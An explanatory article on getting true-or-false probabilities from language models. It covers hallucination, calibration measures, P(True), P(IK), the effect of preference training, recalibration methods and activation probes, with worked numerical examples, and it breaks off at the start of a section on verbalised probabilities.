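# Asking language models for the probability that a statement is true: calibration and hallucination

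## What is being asked, and how a probability is judged

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People who want a fact from a model usually ask an open question, such as "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?", and get a free-form answer, which the model composes itself instead of choosing from a fixed list. They can also give the model a statement and ask only whether it is true, as in "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June. Is this statement true?" The model then replies with a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. A model with no information about Kalai should reply with about 1/365, or 0.003.

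In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 an open question about the birthday of Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers use the term hallucination for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact.

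A commercial product now uses the number form. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI, a company founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released a model called Jev. The company's *Introduction* to Jev lists a question type, "Is this statement true?", that returns a number from 0 to 1 and no text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) claims that Jev cannot hallucinate because it generates no text and its possible outputs are known before it runs.

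Whether that is right depends on what one means by hallucination, and on how far one can trust the number.

### From token probabilities to text

Language models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model usually draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model then computes a fresh set for the position after that. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

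P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token T | prompt, tokens 1 to T−1)

Suppose that after the words "His birthday is" the model spreads its probability over a hundred dates and gives none of them more than 2%. Sampling still picks one date, and the sentence reads the same as if that date had held 99%, because the reader sees only the chosen tokens. Kalai and colleagues do not report the token probabilities behind their three dates, but three different dates in three attempts are what we would expect if the probability were spread over many dates.

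The product above is the probability of one exact wording, not the probability that the text is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, yet the model has to divide its probability between them. Longer texts also tend to get lower products, because each further token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product for a text of T tokens. This makes long and short answers comparable but doesn't correct for paraphrases. Asking whether a supplied statement is true avoids both problems, because the only two replies are "True" and "False", and each can be a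 single token.

There is also a mathematical link between writing true text and recognising it. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are random errors. They use the language model itself as the classifier: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a model trained on error-free text they prove that, approximately,

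error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate in the test

The correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match its training data. Birthdays fit this well. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps. For a date that was absent from training, the classifier can do little better than a coin toss, and generated dates will then be wrong nearly every time. Recognising a valid text is in this sense easier than writing one. But the inequality gives no reason to expect the yes/no errors to disappear, since the same missing knowledge produces both kinds of mistake. (The classifier in the proof also works from the probability of the text, which is not the same thing as a model's reply when someone asks it whether the text is true.)

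### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers do not agree on a definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and they mention another common definition, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. When a model returns only a number, the important distinction is between invented content and a confident wrong judgement.

Invented content is text about something that does not exist. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different made-up title and a wrong year. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, classifies such cases as fact fabrication and distinguishes them from fact contradiction, where the text gets an established fact wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes much the same distinction and considers contradiction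 of established knowledge the most common kind.

A model can make a confident wrong judgement without inventing any text, by assigning a high probability to a false verdict. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these cases delusions and counts them as wrong answers whose confidence is above the average for the model's correct answers on the same set of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, delusions made up 20.8% of all errors on the trivia dataset TriviaQA when the researchers took confidence from token probabilities, and 77.8% when they asked the model to state it. Because the threshold is relative, a model that gives nearly the same high confidence to every answer will show many delusions almost automatically. Still, even the 20.8% figure means that about one error in five came with more confidence than the average correct answer.

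Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked the same questions in an equivalent form that led to a wrong answer. Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to these questions came with high certainty, so a check for low confidence alone would miss them.

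If a model returns 0.97 for "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June", it is badly wrong, but it did not invent the date, since the questioner supplied it. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, published by Tom's Hardware within days of Jev's release, made this point about Jev, saying that the model does not make up statements as chatbots do but can still misclassify.

### The measures

A model is **calibrated** if the probabilities it states match how often the statements are true. For example, about 80% of the statements to which it assigns 80% are true. Calibration applies to a set of answers, so nobody can tell from a single reply, such as 0.003, whether a model is calibrated.

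Checking it takes some grouping. Briggs, in *Class 86*, gives the example of five predictions, 0.048, 0.299, 0.460, 0.753 and 0.790. Each number occurs once, so the observed frequency at each is either 0 or 1 and the comparison is worthless. The remedy is to put similar probabilities into one group and compare the group's average with the share of its statements that turned out true. The **expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

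ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − aₘ|

Here N is the number of statements, nₘ the number in group m, fₘ the share of them that are true, and aₘ their average probability. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used this form with ten groups. An ECE of zero is perfect. The result depends on how the statements are grouped, so ECE figures from papers that group them differently are only roughly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues made ten groups with equal numbers of statements, while others divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals.

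**Discrimination** is how well the probabilities separate true statements from false ones, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. The usual measure is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of true statements with probabilities above the threshold against the share of false statements with probabilities above it. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half.

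AUROC = (W + ½T) / (n₁ × n₀)

W is the number of pairs in which the true statement has the higher probability, T is the number of ties, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false statements. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so any rescaling that preserves the order does not change it, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes.

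The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A model that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of statements. The score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions that it splits into three parts, for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Where all the statements in a group have the same probability, the split is exact:

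Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ/N)(aₘ − fₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/N)(fₘ − f)² + f(1 − f)

with f for the share of true statements overall. The opening term measures miscalibration. The middle term, the resolution, grows as the groups differ from one another in how often they are true. The last depends only on the statements, so no model can change it.

The Brier score is also a **proper scoring rule**, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it actually holds. Write S(p, y) for the score of a report p when the outcome is y. A forecaster who holds the probability q and reports p expects

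q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

and the rule is proper if p = q gives the best value of this expression for every q. Plenty of reasonable-looking scores fail. Take the plain distance |p − y|, with lower better, and a forecaster who holds 0.7. An honest report costs 0.42 in expectation and a report of 1 costs only 0.30, so the score encourages exaggeration. Under the Brier score the honest report costs 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30. ECE is no proper scoring rule either. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push it towards zero by giving every case the overall accuracy.

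### Three models on 100 statements

Three models each give probabilities for the same 100 statements, of which 50 are true. Model A returns 0.5 for all of them. Model B returns 0.9 for 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are true. Model C divides the statements into the same two groups as B but returns 0.99 and 0.01.

| Model | Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
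|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.90 |

B's ECE is 0 because the probability in each group equals the share of true statements. In the 0.9 group, the 45 true statements each have a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the 5 false ones each have 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 4.5. The 0.1 group also totals 4.5, so the Brier score is 9 / 100 = 0.09. The AUROC is calculated over the 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a true and a false statement. B gives the true statement the higher probability in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs and ties in 450. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90.

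Model A is perfectly calibrated but gives its user no way to choose which of the 100 statements to believe. Its ECE is the same as B's. Model C does help with that choice, but it is overconfident. Someone who takes 0.99 at face value expects one false statement in a hundred and finds one in ten. If that person acts on every statement rated above 0.95, they will act on 50 statements with C, 5 of them false, and on none with B. C's overconfidence adds less than a hundredth to its Brier score. In the three-part split, A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.25, B's is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25, and C's is 0.0081 − 0.16 + 0.25.

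C is easy to repair because replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.01 with 0.1 turns it into B. A cannot be repaired this way because it gives every statement the same probability, and changing that number would not distinguish true statements from false ones.

Real models show both faults. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of scoring a model's confidence in its own answers. When Ministral-3-8B stated its confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, the ECE was 0.298 and the AUROC 0.88, a stronger form of C's pattern. The researchers then trained a small network to convert the confidence scores into new ones, using answers already marked right or wrong. The ECE fell to 0.02 and the AUROC hardly changed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a score computed from Qwen-3-4B's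 internal states was closer to A, with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.54. The same method raised the AUROC only to 0.55.

The example also shows how much the ECE depends on the grouping. If all 100 statements are in one group, C's average probability and the share of true statements are both 0.5. The ECE is then 0, because the overestimates among C's high probabilities cancel the underestimates among its low ones.

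Calibration depends on the statements as well as on the model. The **base rate** is the share of true statements among those the model is used on, which is 50% here. Suppose it drops to 10%, and B still gives 0.9 to nine in ten true statements and one in ten false ones. Among 1,000 statements, 90 of the 100 true ones get 0.9, and so do 90 of the 900 false ones, so only half of the statements given 0.9 are true. B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.144, while its AUROC stays at 0.90. A still returns 0.5 for everything, and its ECE is now 0.4.

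Published AUROC figures can be misread because many papers compute them over a model's own answers, to measure whether correct answers got higher confidence than incorrect ones. If B's replies are turned into verdicts, "true" above 0.5 and "false" below, every verdict has a confidence of 0.9. Confidence then doesn't distinguish B's right verdicts from its wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. B's AUROC of 0.90 is also correct, but it measures how well B separates true statements from false ones.

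Developers seldom publish any of these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results for each family but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration rather than a full survey, and name OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

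## Reading the probability from inside the model

The software that runs a language model can read the probability of every possible next token before picking one. To estimate how likely a statement is to be true, a programmer can put the statement and a yes/no question in the prompt, run the model for a single step, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without having the model write a reply.

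### From two scores to one number

For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token k) = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uₖ is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June. Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No." The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.54. The other 0.40 goes to tokens that would begin some different reply, such as "I", "The" or a lower-case "yes". The usual practice is to discard this 0.40 and rescale the other two probabilities so that they sum to 1:

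0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10

The sum over the vocabulary cancels in this division, so the result depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(Yes, rescaled) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_Yes − u_No)))

In the example the score of "No" is 2.2 higher than that of "Yes", which gives 0.10 again.

Rescaling can change which of two statements looks more likely:

| | "Yes" | "No" | All other tokens | "Yes" after rescaling |
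|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Statement 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

For statement 1, the model gives "Yes" a clearly higher probability than the other permitted answer. The probability of "Yes" is low mainly because the model assigns more probability to other ways of starting its reply. Someone who reads only the "Yes" column would therefore put more trust in statement 2.

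Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured the effect of rescaling the probability of "True" against that of "False". They tested open Qwen and Gemma models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, covering six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The raw probability of "True" had an average AUROC of 0.59. Rescaling raised the AUROC to 0.69 and cut the ECE from 0.34 to 0.21.

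The discarded probability can be informative. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.0006 and "No" had 0.0054, the rescaled result would still be 0.10, even though the model would start its reply with something else more than 99% of the time. Some of the discarded probability may be on other wordings of "yes" or "no", and some on a third answer, such as "That is unclear".

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation", 0.25 to "routine follow-up", 0.10 to "insufficient information" and 0.05 to other responses. The first two phrases mean the same thing, so the urgent reading has a total of 0.60. Dixon keeps the last two categories; dropping them and rescaling would raise that total to 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. Dixon treats the 0.60 as a measurement of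 language, which becomes a probability about the patient only after calibration on cases where the truth is known.

Choosing which tokens to read takes some care. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, point out that Llama 2 has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another for "Yes" anywhere in a word. When they classified film reviews, the vocabulary contained only one of these two forms of "Neg", so a programmer who picked the other would have had no score to read.

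### P(True): a model judges its own answers

Most later work on this method builds on the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied four pretrained models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to behave as assistants.

The researchers started with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated on several large collections of questions, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt contained five solved examples. But a model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options. To see whether it could judge each option separately, the researchers replaced the last one with "none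 of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even when given 20 solved examples.

The researchers then tested true/false questions. Each prompt contained a question ("Who was the first president of the United States?"), a proposed answer ("George Washington"), and a choice between "(A) True" and "(B) False". **P(True)** is the probability the model gives to "True". In the first test, they used the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each multiple-choice question, so half the proposed answers were true. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

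In the main experiment, the models judged their own answers on five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in the missing last word of a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school math word problems (GSM8k), and short Python programs (HumanEval). Each model sampled an answer, then received the question and that answer in the true/false format.

Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging answers from people, because a model's own mistakes are answers that it finds plausible. This effect appeared when models of different sizes judged one another's answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was also badly calibrated. It was usually close to 0.5, and on arithmetic it was above 0.5 for almost every answer, right or wrong. With 20 solved examples, the calibration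 became reasonable. The examples improved the AUROC much less, so they mainly changed the level of the probabilities and not their order.

Showing the model several of its own attempts helped too. The prompt listed five sampled answers to a question, then asked whether a particular one was true. For the third US president, the answers were "James Monroe", "Thomas Jefferson" (twice), "John Adams" and "George Washington". Performance improved clearly on tasks with short answers, and less on word problems and programs. A plausible reason is that short answers are easy to compare. If Jefferson comes up twice in five attempts and Monroe once, this is some evidence against Monroe.

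Across all five tasks combined, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers had reason to fear that the gap would shrink, because larger models also write more convincing wrong answers. They conclude that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at writing them. This fits the inequality by Kalai and colleagues, according to which recognising a valid text is easier than producing one, although that result concerns a different classifier.

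### P(IK): a probability before there is an answer

P(True) can be measured only when there is an answer for the model to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that an answer they sample in the ordinary way will be correct. They call this probability **P(IK)**, where IK stands for "I know".

The researchers added a small output layer to the model that produces one number, the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. To make the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the target for that question was about 0.67. Training changed the whole model, not only the new layer.

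The most important test used tasks left out of training. The table compares the largest model after training on trivia alone with the same model after training on the four listed tasks other than GSM8k.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
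| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very good at separating the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it could not, but the probabilities were at the wrong level overall. The Brier score was more than four times as high as when the training included arithmetic. Results were worse on Lambada, where the model gave low probabilities for nearly every passage and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The ability to rank questions therefore carried over to new tasks to some extent, but the calibration often did not.

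P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), and correct hints raised it more than misleading ones did.

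It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is for anyone. The researchers trained two models of equal size on different texts and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the corresponding averages were 0.48 and 0.41. Both models show some self-knowledge, but the difference between questions a model can answer and questions it can't is small.

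### What training on human preferences does

There is a good reason why pretrained models tend to have calibrated token probabilities. During pretraining, the model pays a cost of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "True" is the right continuation in a share q of similar cases, a model that gives it probability p pays on average

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

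This is lowest at p = q. The pretraining cost is therefore a proper scoring rule.

Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that a statement has a 70% chance of being true. A model that replies "True" with probability p earns on average

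0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This increases up to p = 1, so the best strategy is to reply "True" every time, and we can no longer recover the 70% from the token probability. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 without reaching them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) shows the effect in a large commercial model. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after the further training. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same effect in 2022 in an RLHF version of their own models.

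*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps narrow down the cause by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. One was only pretrained, another was also trained on example answers, and the third then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first two, both trained with a proper scoring rule, were fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The paper measures calibration over the meanings of free-form answers rather than over "Yes" and "No", but the argument about the training objective is the same for both. This suggests that the preference step causes the miscalibration, and that training a model to follow instructions need not.

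The error varies widely between models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, had an ECE of 21% in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025).

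### Repairing the numbers with labelled examples

If a model's probabilities are too extreme but in a sensible order, a correction after the fact can fix them. The simplest is **temperature scaling**, which divides all the scores by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. For a yes/no question this means dividing the log-odds:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/τ) × log(p / (1 − p))

A τ above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. Researchers choose τ by finding the value that makes the rescaled probabilities best fit statements whose truth is known, usually measured by the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining. Model C from the three-model example returned 0.99 and 0.01 where the right values were 0.9 and 0.1. The log-odds of 0.99 are 4.60 and those of 0.9 are 2.20, so a temperature of about 2.1 corrects both probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely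 corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three sets of questions.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, τ. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every τ, so the method cannot correct a model that leans towards "Yes" on everything. The best temperature can also depend on details that look unimportant. Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Llama 2 7B on about 10,000 yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. With one pair of "Yes" and "No" tokens, the best temperature was about 1.8 when they kept the probabilities from the whole vocabulary, and about 33 when they rescaled the two tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. With the other pair, the probabilities from the whole vocabulary were badly calibrated at every temperature.

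They recommend **Venn-Abers prediction** instead, which does not assume a particular formula for the correction. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. Because the true answer for a new statement is unknown, the method fits the function twice, once assuming the statement is false and once assuming it is true.

Suppose six labelled statements, ordered from lowest to highest score, are false, false, true, false, true and true. A new statement scores between the third and the fourth.

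1. Assume the new statement is false. The sequence is now false, false, true, **false**, false, true, true. The third to fifth places are out of order, so the fit replaces them with their average, 1/3. Call this p₀.
2. Assume it is true. The sequence is false, false, true, **true**, false, true, true, and the same three places average 2/3. Call this p₁.
3. If a single number is needed, combine the two as p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 0.5 here.

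*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced the method and proved that such predictors are perfectly calibrated. The guarantee applies to whichever of the two probabilities matches the true answer, and nobody knows in advance which one that is. With only six labelled statements, the two are so far apart that the guarantee is of little use, but with thousands they nearly coincide. Giovannotti and Gammerman give the example of a passage about sports brands and the question "Are New Balance and Nike the same company?", for which p₀ was 0.00 and p₁ was 0.04. When they asked whether the band System of a Down has two singers, the values were 0.493 and 0.507. The gap is smaller in the second case, even though the answer is much less certain, because the gap reflects how well the labelled data determine the probability, not how close the probability is to 0 or 1.

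In their experiment, about 2,500 labelled questions were enough for a consistently low ECE with both pairs of tokens and at all but very low temperatures, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The guarantee assumes that the new statements come from the same population as the labelled ones, so the correction has to be fitted again if the base rate changes.

Labelled examples can be expensive, so some researchers try to do without them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* uses a pretrained model's confidence as the target for calibrating a post-trained model. With Gemma-3-12B as the pretrained model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. The ECE of a DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical questions.

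As with model A, no correction of this type can separate statements that have the same probability. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. Recalibration brought the average ECE below 5% on most of the paper's benchmarks, but users of GPT-4o Mini still cannot tell safer answers from riskier ones among the nearly half of MMLU questions that it answered with confidence 1.0. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes another correction, warns that better calibration may lead people to trust outputs that are still wrong.

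### Classifiers on the model's internal state

A language model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in its last step. Before that, it processes the text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. If the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, a separate program might be able to extract it without asking the model anything.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built such a program and called it SAPLMA. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". They ran each statement through the language model, recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer, and trained a small neural network to turn these into a probability that the statement is true. To make sure the network did not just learn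 facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

SAPLMA's average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, an open model from 2022, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%. For both models, a layer in the middle or somewhat later worked better than the last one. Accuracy differed a lot by topic. With Llama 2, it was 92% for statements about cities and 69% for statements about chemical elements. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether the statements were true hardly worked. Accuracy was at most 52% without examples and averaged 54% with three or five examples from the same topic.

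The paper also shows why the probability a model assigns to a sentence is no substitute for the probability that the sentence is true. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times as high as "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", partly because the first sentence is shorter. SAPLMA gave 0.03 to the false sentence and 0.90 to the true one. But SAPLMA also made mistakes, such as giving 0.05 to the true sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player.

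SAPLMA did less well on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, because it classified about 70% of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. The best AUROC was 0.76, so SAPLMA was considerably better at ranking the sentences than at setting the level of their probabilities. A cut-off of about 0.88, chosen using some of the sentences, raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, a stronger model, was right 84% of the time when simply asked about the same sentences, so part of what SAPLMA achieved was to get more out of a weak model.

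### How well it works with models of 2026

The poor results with OPT-6.7b do not hold for newer small models. *Truth in Contrast* uses statements on the same six topics as SAPLMA. On these statements, P(True), rescaled against "False", performed well above chance without solved examples, though its performance depended heavily on the kind of model and on the prompt. In the table, "instruction-tuned" models have had further training to follow instructions, and "chat format" uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply.

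| Model | Prompt | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Plain text | 0.182 | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| Pretrained | Chat format | 0.229 | 0.289 | 0.65 |
| Instruction-tuned | Plain text | 0.197 | 0.246 | 0.75 |
| Instruction-tuned | Chat format | 0.239 | 0.320 | 0.55 |

P(True) was barely better than guessing for instruction-tuned models in chat format, which is how people normally use them. The overall AUROC of 0.69 averages this case with the two that use plain text.

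In the last row's setting, the raw probability of "True" had an ECE of 0.499 and a Brier score of 0.497. With half the statements true, a model that returned 0 every time would score almost exactly the same. But rescaling against "False" lowered the Brier score to 0.320, which would have been impossible if "False" had held the rest of the probability. For many statements, then, both permitted answers must have had very little probability, with nearly all of it on other tokens. The rescaled number was the ratio of two tiny probabilities, so it is not surprising that it carried little information.

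Even the best Brier score in the table, 0.240, is barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. An AUROC of 0.78 shows that the scores are useful for ranking statements, so a correction fitted on labelled examples should help. Without one, a score of 0.9 can't be relied on to mean a 90% chance that the statement is true. AUROC also varied by language, averaging 0.74 in English, 0.64 in Hindi and 0.63 in Thai on translations of the same statements.

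Srey and colleagues propose turning the question round. Instead of asking whether a statement is true, they measure how probable the statement is after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same words with "false". Whatever makes a sentence improbable in general, such as rare words, affects both measurements and largely cancels. With q₁ and q₀ for the two probabilities and π for the base rate, their estimate is

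P = σ( log q₁ − log q₀ + log(π / (1 − π)) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

In practice they divide the log-probabilities by the length of the statement and average over five wordings. Azaria and Mitchell tried a simpler version of this comparison on OPT-6.7b in 2023 and got 56% accuracy. With the newer models, the comparison matched P(True) on AUROC (0.69) and had a lower ECE (0.115 against 0.206) and Brier score (0.241 against 0.269).

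Part of that gain in ECE comes from dividing by length, which keeps the differences in log-probability small, so the estimates tend to stay near 0.5. Such estimates give a low ECE when half the statements are true. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −2.1 after "true" and −2.3 after "false", the difference is 0.2, and with a base rate of 50% the estimate is 0.55. In Hindi the ECE was only 0.06, but the AUROC was 0.58 and the Brier score 0.248, which is close to the results for model A, which returned 0.5 for everything. The researchers warn against reading the low ECE in Hindi and Thai as a sign of knowledge.

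They also tested how calibration depends on the base rate. When they varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% while the formula still assumed 50%, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to about 0.4 at the extremes. Putting the correct base rate into the formula lowered the ECE to as little as 0.04, with no retraining and no change in the AUROC. Someone who checks statements from an unknown source will often not know the correct base rate.

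These models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the statements are short and simple. Larger models usually had a higher AUROC, although in the Gemma-4 family a smaller model scored higher than the 12-billion-parameter one. We therefore can't infer from these results how well P(True) would work with the largest commercial models, and nobody outside the company can check this for many of them.

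### Which models show their token probabilities

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Qwen-3.5 or Gemma-4, both from 2026. Users can read every score and activation, so they can use all the methods above. SAPLMA and P(IK) need access to a model's internal state, so they work only with open-weight models or inside the company that owns the model.

Users of a closed model can read only the probabilities that the company's programming interface returns. OpenAI's interface has returned token probabilities for GPT-4o, but only for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, so "Yes" or "No" may be missing if other tokens are more likely. In 2025 OpenAI did not return them for its reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic did not return them for any Claude model. Companies change these rules from one model to the next, so the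 only safe guide is the documentation for the particular version.

Reasoning models also raise a problem that better access would not solve. By the time such a model reaches its verdict, its working may already have concluded that the statement is false, and "No" will then have a probability close to 1 however doubtful the matter looked at the start. The probability we want is an average over all the chains of working the model might have produced:

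P(Yes | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(Yes | prompt, r)

with r for a chain of working. Estimating it means running the model many times on the same statement, which removes the main attraction of the method, that it takes a single step.

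## Asking the model to state a probability

A user can ask a model for a probability directly: "How likely is it that this statement is true? Answer with a percentage." The model then writes something like "85%". Getting this **verbalised probability** doesn't require access to token probabilities, so the method works with closed models. It also suits reasoning models, which can write out their working before stating the number.

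### Why the number need not match a frequency

A model writes "85%" the way it writes any other text, by sampling tokens. Suppose that after the word "Probability:" it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.2 to "60". The 0.5 is the chance that the model will answer 95%, not the chance that the statement is true. If someone asks many times, the answers will average about 86.5%.

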